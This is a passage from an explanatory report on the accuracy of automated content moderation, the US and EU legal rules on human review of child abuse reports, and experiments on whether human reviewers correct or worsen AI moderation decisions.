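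The same reasoning works for any platform:

Share violating = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − 2 × recall + recall ÷ precision)

This share is 1.1% for YouTube's user content (0.0108 ÷ 0.9987) and about 96% for TikTok. No random sample of TikTok posts would contain so many violations, so TikTok presumably tested its software mostly on items that had already been flagged. Recall on such a sample reveals little about the violations that nobody noticed. X and Pinterest seem to have done something similar.

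Facebook's figures imply a sample much closer to ordinary posts, where violations are harder to find. Its recall of 52% may therefore reflect a harder test than TikTok's 94%, so the two figures cannot show which company's software is better.

Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from the same sample. They might be averages over several systems or countries. Snap replaced its first report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) about a month after publishing it, so the figures may also have changed.

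TikTok's figures suggest that reported accuracy depends heavily on how it is calculated. TikTok (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, before the template applied. For the next six months it reported 91.8%, which would mean an error rate about ten times as high. A change in the calculation is a more likely explanation than a sudden drop in quality.

### Possible reasons for YouTube's low recall

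Trujillo and colleagues question how to interpret YouTube's recall and give no explanation from the company. YouTube may have counted as detected only the violations that software handled alone. YouTube writes on a help page that its systems usually flag content to a trained reviewer before any action is taken. If violations confirmed by a reviewer counted as misses for the software, recall would be low even if the software had found most violations. This would fit an earlier report in which Google wrote that software first detects the vast majority of the content YouTube acts on.

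However, YouTube attributes much more of its moderation to software alone in its standardised report than in its database entries. The more violations software removes by itself, the less plausible this explanation for a recall of 0.15% becomes. YouTube may have used an unusual sample, or the figure may be a mistake.

For the first half of 2025, Google reported YouTube's violative view rate instead of precision or recall. The rate was 0.14–0.15% of views worldwide in the second quarter. Google called it a good indication of how well its automated systems protect users, because those systems detect most violations. But the rate reflects the combined work of software and reviewers, so it doesn't measure how well either would perform alone.

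### Missing languages

Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for each of the 24 official EU languages. X covered seven. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat gave figures by country, although many countries have several languages and some languages span several countries. Pinterest did not break its figures down by language or country.

Google's figures for Maps, which predate the template, are a better example because readers can tell what the percentages measure. People checked random samples of reviews, photos and other user contributions, and Google published the margin of error for each language. Automated decisions were right for 93% of English contributions but only 72% of Maltese ones, with a margin of error from 64% to 79%. However, Google Maps is not a social network, and accuracy has the weakness described above.

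### Contradictions over automation

The database and the reports should contain roughly the same decisions, but for some platforms they do not. The next table shows this with counts of the actions that platforms took on their own initiative in the second half of 2025 because something broke their rules.

| | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
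| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |

YouTube's database entries cover less than 1% of the actions on user content in its report, so they are a poor guide to how much of its moderation is automatic. Trujillo and colleagues cannot tell which source is more accurate, or whether the gaps come from mistakes or different ways of counting.

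X's moderation appears almost entirely manual because X labels nearly all its decisions in the database as not automated. It also dates practically all of them to the day the user posted the content, and Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible. Human reviewers could have handled the number of decisions, since X filed about 220,000 statements in six months, roughly one a day for each of its 1,059 reviewers. But it is hard to believe that users reported nearly all of these posts, and that reviewers dealt with them, on the day they were posted.

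Other parts of X's entries look just as doubtful. Almost all of them describe the content as synthetic media, meaning artificially generated or altered, and only a few dozen describe it as text, though X consists largely of text. X may be filling in some fields with default values. Its entries also concern only illegal content, so they cover about 1% of its moderation and leave out the 20.9 million actions it reported taking under its own rules.

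Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation, yet Meta marked none of its 237 million database entries as fully automated. This may be because Meta counts people's earlier work, such as training the classifier, as human involvement. If so, the label does not show whether a person looked at the post. Similarly, Pinterest reports that software acts alone in most cases, but marks 99% of its database entries as partially automated.

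TikTok's figures are more consistent. It labels 91% of its database entries as fully automated, close to the automated share of removals in its own reports.

Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define full and partial automation more precisely and to check reports automatically before publication. Automatic checks would catch missing languages and impossible totals, but detecting that a platform consistently used the wrong label would require evidence from outside the platform's own reports.

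### Delay as a sign of human review

The delay between a post and its label can provide some of that evidence. If a label appears five seconds after a post, a person almost certainly did not decide on it. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, applied this idea to Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users. Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as an open data stream, so the researchers could measure the delay for more than 10 million labels from 2025. They also labelled samples of posts themselves to estimate precision.

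| Label | Median delay | Time by which 95% had the label | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 5.5 seconds | 55 seconds | 100% |
| Nudity | 8.1 seconds | 32 days | 94% |
| Self-harm | 10.2 seconds | 10 days | 92% |
| Removed post | 8.5 hours | 14 days | – |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 52 days | 51% |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 59 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 80 days | 67% |

Bluesky's transparency report mostly confirms what the delays suggest about which labels people applied. It lists the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats as manual. People applied 18% of the nudity labels and 8% of the self-harm labels, which fits the small share of those labels that took days to appear.

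The method can rule out human involvement much more reliably than it can prove it. A long delay may mean that a reviewer thought hard about a post, but it may also mean that nobody reported the post for a week, or that software scanned old material. Pinterest, for example, reports that software takes most of its decisions alone, yet its median decision came 372 days after a user posted the content. On Bluesky, labels took longer when a post contained a preview of an outside website, because the software had to fetch the image first.

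Half of the removed posts received the label between 7.3 and 9.7 hours after publication, a narrow range for more than 200,000 decisions. Singh and colleagues take the delay as a sign of human oversight, but a program that ran at fixed times could produce a similar pattern.

The label for sexual art shows another limit. Its median delay was 10.8 days, which suggests human involvement, but Bluesky's 2025 report lists none of these labels as manual. Singh and colleagues resolve the conflict by citing Bluesky's report for 2024, where the company explains that staff mainly used the label when artists appealed against a mistaken one. That is plausible, but the delay could be interpreted only with information from the company.

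*Trading nuance for scale* finds a similar pattern in the EU database, where automated decisions tend to come faster than manual ones. But the study had to rely on the platforms' labels to tell which decisions were automated. Even where a delay is a correct sign that a person was involved, it cannot show whether that person examined the post or just accepted the software's suggestion.

### What Bluesky's errors show

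Singh and colleagues found a precision of 84% across all the labels they checked. They sampled about the same number of posts for each label, but Bluesky uses the pornography label far more than any other. Weighting each label by how often Bluesky uses it raises precision to about 95%. Both figures are valid, so a platform that publishes a single average without explaining its weights could choose the more flattering one.

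Precision was 90% for the mostly automated labels and 76% for those with more human oversight. The automated labels mostly concern what an image shows, while the others concern rudeness, hostility and threats, where people often disagree, so the gap doesn't show that software decides better than people. Most of the posts with the more human-reviewed labels were also replies, and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation, so Bluesky's moderators may have had good reasons that the researchers couldn't see.

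To estimate recall, the researchers read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of these, all with automated labels, for a recall of 22%. Because the sample contained so few harmful posts, the true figure could be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Bluesky had labelled none of the 17 harmful posts in categories it mostly handles manually, probably because moderators seldom see a post unless someone reports it.

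Bluesky has also published a version of the rules that turn a classifier's scores into labels, so Singh and colleagues could investigate why the software missed posts. They took 336 posts with automated labels and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Of these unlabelled posts, 36 were harmful ones that Bluesky had missed. In 22 cases the classifier's score was too low to trigger a label, and in the other 14 no rule covered what the classifier had detected. Sending posts that score just below the threshold to reviewers could catch many of the 22, but catching the other 14 would require new rules.

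### Comparing decisions with and without reviewers

Among large platforms, Meta's figures come closest to comparing automated moderation with moderation that includes human reviewers. Automated moderation on Facebook had a precision of 96% in the EU in late 2025. Meta put the worldwide precision of all Facebook removals, including those by reviewers, at just above 90% for part of the same period. This gap does not show that reviewers lower precision, because the two figures cover different countries, Meta may have calculated them differently, and reviewers tend to get the harder cases.

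Even if every platform published an error rate for its reviewers, the difference in difficulty between their cases and the software's would distort the comparison. Suppose software decides 900 easy cases and gets 98% right, while people decide 100 hard ones and get 85% right. If the software would have got only 70% of the hard cases right, the reviewers prevented 15 mistakes despite their lower accuracy.

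A fair test would start from a random sample of all posts, including those that nobody had flagged. Software alone would decide whether to remove each post, and reviewers would then decide on the same posts with the software's help. Independent experts would judge each post without knowing either decision. Regulators would also need the number of correct removals, wrongful removals, missed violations and posts correctly left up, for each rule and language. Anyone could then use those counts to calculate precision, recall and the share of sampled posts that broke the rules.

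The EU template requires none of these comparisons. Its complaint figures do not provide them either, because platforms report how many decisions they reversed but not whether software or a person made the original ones. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 56% of the decisions it ruled on after a complaint. Most of the reversals concerned restrictions on earning money from videos.

The DSA provides a way to get better evidence. Approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms to study the risks their services create, and those platforms must undergo an independent audit every year. Researchers with access to the posts and a record of who made each decision could run the test on past decisions, although they would still need experts to judge the posts again. The Commission could also require platforms to report the accuracy of human reviewers in the template.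 That would be simpler, but the results would mean little unless software and reviewers were tested on the same posts.

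## Reports of child abuse material: when the law asks whether a person looked

When a US platform reports suspected child abuse images, whether a person or software made the moderation decision can determine if police may open the file and if a conviction survives an appeal. In other moderation decisions, the distinction often matters only for statistics.

US federal law does not require companies to search for child abuse material, but once a company learns of an apparent offence, it must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards the report to police. A company that knowingly fails to report can be fined. The law does not require an employee to view the file before reporting it.

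*United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), a federal appeals court ruling, describes how Google could report a file that no one had viewed. A trained employee looks at an image and confirms that it appears to show child abuse. Software then converts the image into a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. If another user later uploads a file with a matching hash, Google's system can report it automatically. As far as the court record showed, Google kept only the hashes, so it had no copy of the original image to show the police.

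### The four images in Wilson's email

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. Under the private-search doctrine, police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they generally need a warrant to go further. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in two cases about parcels. In 1980, it ruled against FBI agents who had no warrant when they watched films from a misdelivered package. The recipients had only read the labels on the boxes. In 1984, it allowed federal agents to look again at white powder that FedEx employees had already found in a damaged parcel.

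In June 2015, Google's software matched four attachments in Luke Wilson's email account. Google's report gave each one an industry code for a sexual act involving a prepubescent child. Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened the files. An agent in San Diego opened them without a warrant, then described them in detail to get a warrant for the whole account. The agent found messages there in which Wilson offered to pay for new abuse material. Officers found thousands more images in Wilson's home, and a court sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

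The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, overturned the conviction in September 2021. Berzon reasoned that the agent had learned far more from the pictures than from the code, and that opening them was a new intrusion because no Google employee had seen them. The government argued that an employee had once viewed identical images, but Berzon answered that those came from other people's files and that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. If police find incriminating papers in one house and a note that a neighbour has copies, they still need a warrant to take the neighbour's copies.

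Wilson's lawyer, Devin Burstein, said in Bloomberg Law's *Google-Flagged Child Porn Case Shows Court Split on Privacy* that a picture conveys far more information than a hash match.

Unviewed files can still be useful to police after the ruling. Berzon accepted that a fuller account of Google's screening process might have justified a warrant even without a description of the images. The San Diego task force had already begun getting a warrant before opening any file the company had not viewed, so a company that saves work by skipping human review creates more for the police.

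### Courts that ruled the other way

Two other federal appeals courts had allowed police to open matched files without a warrant. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit compared opening the file to a chemical test that merely confirms a powder is cocaine. Berzon found the comparison weak because a drug test gives only a yes or no, while a photograph also reveals faces, a room and perhaps other people.

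The Sixth Circuit made a better argument in *United States v. Miller* (2020) by asking whether Google's matching was reliable enough that police would learn nothing significant by opening the file. Miller had not challenged the technology's reliability, so the court accepted a finding that it was "highly reliable". Wilson did challenge its reliability, and the privacy group EPIC argued in *United States v. Wilson*, its brief to the California Supreme Court, that no evidence established the accuracy of Google's proprietary system.

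The legal benefit of more accurate software depends on which court's ruling applies. Better matching strengthens the case for opening a file without a warrant under *Miller*, but under *Wilson* even a perfect match is no substitute for an employee viewing the user's own file. *Miller* offers little support for opening files without a warrant when a classifier flags them as new abuse material, because nobody has previously looked at a matching image.

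A California state appeals court upheld the search of the same four images in 2020, so the two courts disagreed about whether it was lawful. NCMEC cannot easily solve the problem by opening files itself. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), the Tenth Circuit treated NCMEC as part of the government or its agent, so its staff, like police, could exceed a company's private search.

### What investigators receive

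NCMEC received 21.3 million reports containing more than 61.8 million files in 2025, according to its publication *The Work Never Stops* (2026). These totals do not show how many of the files company employees had viewed. NCMEC passed on more than 53,000 reports as urgent, or about one in 400, after a review that included staff reading chats and examining files by hand.

The REPORT Act of 2024 expanded what companies must report. Our Rescue's *Children at Risk* (2025) relays NCMEC's view that the change explains much of the increase in reports in the first half of 2025, so growth in reports is not in itself a sign of careless automation.

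Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports in the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta. US investigators told the Guardian that many of Meta's tips were "just kind of junk", according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *Meta's AI sending junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say*. Some tips described nothing criminal. Others suggested a crime, but the images, videos or text that police needed were missing or redacted. These complaints are hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people, not AI, will decide on reports to the police, unless the tips predate the promise or people check only some of them.

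Amazon AI Services submitted more than 1 million reports in 2025, about 5% of the national total. The Washington Times (2026) reported that NCMEC had told Senator Charles Grassley that police could act on none of them because they identified no suspect or location. Better human review would prevent only some unusable reports. A reviewer could have stopped Meta's tips about lawful conduct, but looking at an image would not have told Amazon's staff who had uploaded it.

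The threat of a fine also encourages companies to report doubtful cases, while police bear most of the cost of a useless report.

### Human confirmation in the EU

In December 2020, EU privacy law began to cover private messages and webmail, removing the legal basis for scanning them. Reports about EU countries fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, until a temporary exemption in 2021 let companies scan voluntarily.

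Companies that use the exemption must ensure human oversight of the technology. A person must also confirm any new image, or any suspected solicitation of a child (grooming), before the company reports it. Software may report a match with known material without human confirmation, so under the EU rule Google could still have reported Wilson's attachments without anyone opening them.

Detecting new material is more error-prone than matching known images, which is a good technical reason to treat it differently. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), its second review of the exemption, cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used matching tool, produces at most one false match in 50 billion. For new images, it cites a classifier from the child-protection group Thorn with a precision of 99% and a false positive rate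 of 0.1%. The classifier's two figures could both be right only if about a tenth or more of the test images showed abuse.

Ordinary traffic contains far less abuse material. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as abuse material. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of that many items would produce 9.6 million false alarms. Reviewers working at 100 items an hour could clear them in 96,000 hours, about a year's work for 50 full-time staff. A company could afford that, and could reduce the number of false alarms by raising the classifier's threshold, though it would then miss more abuse. Without human review, those false alarms could become millions of false reports to the authorities.

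### Five companies and several kinds of error

Five companies reported data to the Commission for 2023 and 2024. Three gave usable error figures, which measure different things.

| | 2023 | 2024 | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | A match that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | An action reversed after an appeal |
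| Yubo | 20% | 13% | A grooming flag on which moderators took no action |

LinkedIn found only three abuse images in two years and reported no errors. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate an error rate, although it had reversed decisions connected with 34 items.

Meta's low figures count only mistakes that users challenged, and users appealed about 7% of its actions in 2023 and 5% in 2024. Google's figures are more informative because its confirmed and rejected items add up exactly to the number that its software flagged. This suggests that people checked every match, including those that the law lets software report without human review. Checking all 1,834 items might take one person 18 hours. It is unclear whether these checks came before or after the reports to NCMEC.

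Google's error rate is also far higher than PhotoDNA's rate of one in 50 billion, partly because Google divides its errors by the number of matches, not by everything it scans. Reviewers may also disagree with the colleague who first classified an image, and even perfect matching would repeat that colleague's mistakes.

Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, provides the clearest evidence for human confirmation. It identified 3,742 cases of solicitation in the EU in 2024. If all of them began as automatic flags, a 13% error rate means that moderators rejected about 560 other flags. Without moderators, the users in those 560 cases might have been reported as suspected groomers.

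The Commission concluded that it could not tell from its data whether the scanning was proportionate, but that nothing indicated it was disproportionate. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against message scanning, objects that the Commission could not link the reports to a specific number of convictions. The criticism is fair, but missing data does not show that scanning fails. The Commission also points to thousands of identified children, but many countries' counts include victims police found by other means.

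Danish figures give some idea of how many reports police can use. Denmark opened 2,474 cases from 7,556 reports in 2022, and 2,097 cases from 10,918 reports in 2024. The ratio of cases to reports fell from about a third to about a fifth. Poorer reports could explain the fall, but so could duplicates or a shortage of investigators.

### The exemption lapses and returns

The exemption was due to expire on 3 April 2026. On 26 March, the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat said they would continue to scan voluntarily. The exemption's requirement of human confirmation was not in force for almost four months, even though some of the scanning it had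 governed was expected to continue.

EU ministers approved a replacement in July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection*. The replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lasts until 3 April 2028. It keeps the rule on human confirmation and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Companies must report their error rates within six months after it enters into force, so the first figures are due in early 2027.

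Negotiations on a permanent law continue, with the next session scheduled for 8 December 2026. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators have not settled whether voluntary scanning may cover new images and grooming. If they limit it to known material, the current confirmation rule will no longer apply to anything. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament also wants scanning to target particular users and require a judge's approval, but the Commission and the member states' governments oppose this.

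### Who pays for a person to look

There is little evidence that either arrangement led companies to fund more review. US law gives them no direct reason to, since police have to apply for the extra warrants, though some companies may fund more review anyway. In 2021, Apple intended to have people verify matches before it reported users, but it delayed its scanning plan after privacy advocates objected.

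The EU rule gives companies a stronger reason to use human reviewers, but they can avoid the expense by searching only for known material. Of the five companies that reported to the Commission, only Google and Yubo said they used AI to find new images. Both described human review, and Google said that in 2023 people systematically checked possible new material before reporting it. The rule may have led the companies to do this, or they may have been doing it already. The Commission's review contains no reviewer numbers that could settle the question.

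For known images, the harm to reviewers is a bigger obstacle to human review than the cost. More than 2 million of Meta's reports in the last quarter of 2025 concerned shared photos and videos. If people viewed one file per report at 100 an hour, Meta would need about 43 full-time reviewers, a tiny part of its workforce. But each reviewer would look at more than 45,000 files of suspected child abuse in three months. Hash matching spares people from seeing the same abuse repeatedly, and a duty to view every match would remove that benefit.

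Human confirmation also intrudes on privacy. A stranger has to look at a parent's innocent photograph of a child in the bath to clear it. In the Microsoft example, reviewers would see 9.6 million lawful private items in a year. This is still less intrusive than a false report to the police, which shows the photograph to more people and exposes its owner to an investigation.

Review also takes time, and a grooming report that waits for a moderator may reach police after the child has sent an image. Police backlogs can cause much longer delays. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to deal with low-priority NCMEC reports, some dating back to 2018. Swedish authorities also said that some reports described nothing illegal in Sweden. A reviewer who knew Swedish law could have kept some of those out of the queue.

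## Whether reviewers correct AI mistakes: the experiments

Lawmakers who require a person to check a grooming report or a complaint about a deleted post assume that the person will notice when the software is wrong. Researchers can test this by measuring how often the AI alone, people alone, and people with the AI's help are right. The AI is helping people if they do better with it than without it, but they are improving on its decisions only if they also do better than the AI alone.

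### Better than people alone, but not better than both

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g, which also includes a small correction for sample size:

g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

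People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On tasks where people choose from a fixed set of options, as moderators usually do, this second gap was slightly larger (g = −0.27).

These averages combine opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One of the pooled studies found both patterns with AI systems that were equally accurate on two tasks:

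| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does with a flagged post.

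If Meta is right that its models make fewer mistakes than its reviewers, its case resembles the hotel-review case, and letting reviewers make the final decision on every post would probably lower accuracy. But a platform may not know in advance whether people or software will do better on a given rule in a given language. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that people alone can be the right comparison where the law rules out full automation, as the DSA does for complaints. People assisted by AI usually do better than people alone.

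Most of the AI in those experiments was older than today's language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Again, people did better with AI than without it (0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few studies had measured the AI alone. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

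Results tended to be better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis provided little evidence on this, because only three of its experiments had divided the work in advance. The newer evidence is still correlational, and experiments with divided work may differ from the others in other ways.

### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error (Green, 2021). In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by confirming the removal of an innocent post. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it, for example by overlooking a threat in a post scored as harmless.

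*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions. Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors, while people who favoured automation relied on it too much. Two review teams using the same software could therefore have quite different error rates.

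More accurate software may also make reviewers less careful. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a person working with a better AI can get worse results. More precise AI assessments reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, according to a later summary by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky.

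People also make the opposite mistake of overriding correct AI output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' accuracy on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew.

Reviewers may also worry about how relying on AI looks to their managers. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 US remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback could extend their contracts. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they followed it less and their performance fell. A platform that monitors how often its reviewers agree with the software could therefore change their decisions.

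### Letting moderators decide when to trust the model

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked people to define in advance where the AI model was reliable, instead of checking each of its decisions. They recruited 240 crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, and analysed results from 234. Each worker searched real comments and chose at least ten keywords. The system then reported a comment only if it contained one of the keywords and the model classified it as toxic.

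Three groups saw the model's predictions, with different amounts of explanation. A fourth group worked without the model, using rules that reported every comment containing a chosen word, much as Reddit's filter does.

On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, combining the model with the keyword rules gave higher precision than using either alone. On Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker, the combination was still more precise than the model alone, but not more precise than the rules alone. Explanations did not improve precision, and one kind, a list of the words that most influenced the model, may have reduced it. On Reddit, workers who saw this list did worse than those who had no model at all, possibly because they picked common swear words from it that Reddit users often use harmlessly.

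The method lets one person's judgement affect thousands of comments without the labour of reviewing each one. But the workers were not trained moderators. The experiment also tested precision much more than recall, because comments outside the workers' rules received no action. Still, a trial on a Reddit forum showed a need for such control. The forum's moderators asked Lai and colleagues to shut down a version of the model because it raised too many false alarms.

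### Dividing cases between people and AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested dividing decisions between people and an AI based on the AI's confidence. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. The AI, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, had no internet access and gave a probability, x, that each statement was true.

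If the software simply acts on that probability, it will be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The researchers needed to know how often people are right when they see the same probability, which they called V(x). The best policy is then:

Let the AI decide when max(x, 1 − x) > V(x), and otherwise ask a person.

They estimated V(x) from 1,501 participants, who each judged 30 statements. When the AI gave a 50% probability, its answer was no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better by following it. The researchers then tested five arrangements on new participants, who judged 80,000 statements in total. The table also shows the accuracy of the AI alone.

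| Who decides | AI's assessment shown to people? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | – | 73.3% |
| People decide every case | No | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | Yes, as a probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case | Yes, in three broad levels | 72.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Yes, as a probability | 74.9% |

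People who had to decide every case did better when they saw the AI's assessment, but still slightly worse than the AI alone. Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked better than either, and showing people the assessment then made almost no difference. Human judgement was useful mainly where the AI was unsure.

The main problem in this experiment was participants' overconfidence in their own judgment, not automation bias. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting participants' neglect of the AI. They suggest that amateurs may overestimate their own ability, whereas professionals such as radiologists know their ability but distrust outside advice. Moderators might resemble either group, so training that works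 for one group could fail with the other.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They didn't run a new experiment, but combined Sol's answers with what they had learned about people's responses. With web access, Sol was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision after seeing its assessment, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, a quarter more mistakes. The most accurate way to split the statements between people and Sol would give people 13.9% of them and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 percentage points above Sol alone.

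Even this estimate may understate the model's advantage. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and found that in 12 of them the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous. But the estimate could also overstate the advantage, because it assumes that people would respond to Sol as they did to GPT-4o, and they might learn to trust a better model more.

These results do not transfer directly to moderation. Participants could look up a fact about a footballer or a town, but a reviewer cannot look up whether an insult was a joke between friends. The gain from dividing cases between people and AI also depends on different cases being hard for each. In the fact-checking experiment, the statements on which the AI was confident were only slightly easier for people. For moderation, *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) compares how 1,854 US adults and six reasoning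 models judged the same pairs of posts. If the posts that are hard for a model are also hard for reviewers, sending those posts to reviewers will help less than it did in fact-checking.

### Tests closer to moderators' work

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) note in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that few experiments involve working moderators. They tested whether explaining a model's output helped real moderators work faster. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations cut decision time by 7.4%, so someone who reviews 700 posts a day could review about 756, or spend the saved time on difficult ones. The speed gain does not show that the decisions improved.

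An explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this on 450 people who were reporting illegal posts under the DSA, which happens before any moderator sees the posts. Participants looked at a feed of 12 posts, two of which were illegal under German law, and chose the legal provision that applied. One group had no help, another saw a single AI suggestion with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For each participant with AI help, the researchers deliberately included an error in the help for one of the two illegal posts.

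When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The single suggestion sped up decisions when it was correct, but it did not improve people's written reasons and sometimes made them worse. This is good evidence against showing reviewers only a label and its justification, although trained staff may be harder to mislead than ordinary users.

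In a related approach, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, trained a language model to point out relevant information that an existing recommendation had missed, instead of defending the recommendation. In a preregistered moderation study, each participant judged 28 conversations, and the researchers compared this help with an AI label and with no help. They report that the added information improved people's decisions. The approach is promising because a reviewer who sees only the software's reasoning has little chance of spotting what it overlooked.

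Community Notes, X's system for adding explanatory notes to misleading posts, provides evidence from a live platform. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines notes that AI drafted and people helped revise. Human suggestions made the drafts more helpful, especially when they challenged the main claim. But these joint notes reached the "helpful" status needed for display less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone. This does not prove that collaboration made notes worse, because too few people took part and the joint notes mostly concerned posts that had attracted no other notes.

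Some professional moderators say AI help has made their work harder. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 of them. One had used an AI tool for more than a year and said it could not reliably spot abuse. Such accounts can reveal failures that a controlled test leaves out, but they don't provide an error rate, and the moderators feared the tools would replace them.

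### Disagreement and time pressure

When reviewers disagree with each other, it is harder to tell whether they have corrected a mistake. In the Twitter study described earlier, Tonneau and colleagues found only moderate agreement among native speakers labelling hate speech. Meta has two people label some posts, so it could calculate how often its trained reviewers disagree, but its published precision figures do not include that rate.

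The closest evidence from professional work is Aviv Barnoy's comparison of moderators, AI and users. The study used real comments moderated through OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections, and collected 8,588 decisions from 863 users. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Who should moderate 'toxic' online content*, users would have left about two-thirds of the comments online. The professional moderators were stricter than both the users and the AI, and they disagreed with the AI mostly in certain categories, especially hate speech. Users often agreed that a comment was objectionable but did not think it should be removed. Some apparent errors are therefore disagreements about the penalty, which better detection would not resolve.

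If two reviewers are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 18% of posts (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and both be wrong on 1%. If a third such reviewer settles the disagreements, the final error rate is 2.8%, with an average of 2.18 reviews per post. But if all three see the same wrong flag and tend to accept it, their mistakes will no longer be independent, and they will agree more often without being more accurate.

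Time pressure could make this worse. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green saying that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Time pressure is a plausible explanation for poor oversight, but Green's remark doesn't measure its effect.

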